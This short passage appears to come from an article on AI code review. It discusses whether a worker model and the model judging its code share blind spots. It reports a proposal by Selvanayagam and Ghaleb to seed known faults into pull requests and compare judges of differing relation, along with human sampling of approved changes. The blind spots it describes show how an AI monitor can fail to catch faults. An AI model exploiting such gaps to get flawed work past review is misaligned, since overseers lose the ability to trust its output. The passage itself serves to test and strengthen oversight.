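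Selvanayagam and Ghaleb point out that public records can't show whether worker and judge share blind spots, because the records don't identify the actual faults in the code or, in most cases, the models used. They propose adding known faults to realistic pull requests and comparing reviews by the same model as the worker, a related model and an unrelated one. A team could do this with its own code. It could also have an experienced engineer examine a random sample of the changes that every judge passed without comment, to get at least a rough count of the faults they missed.
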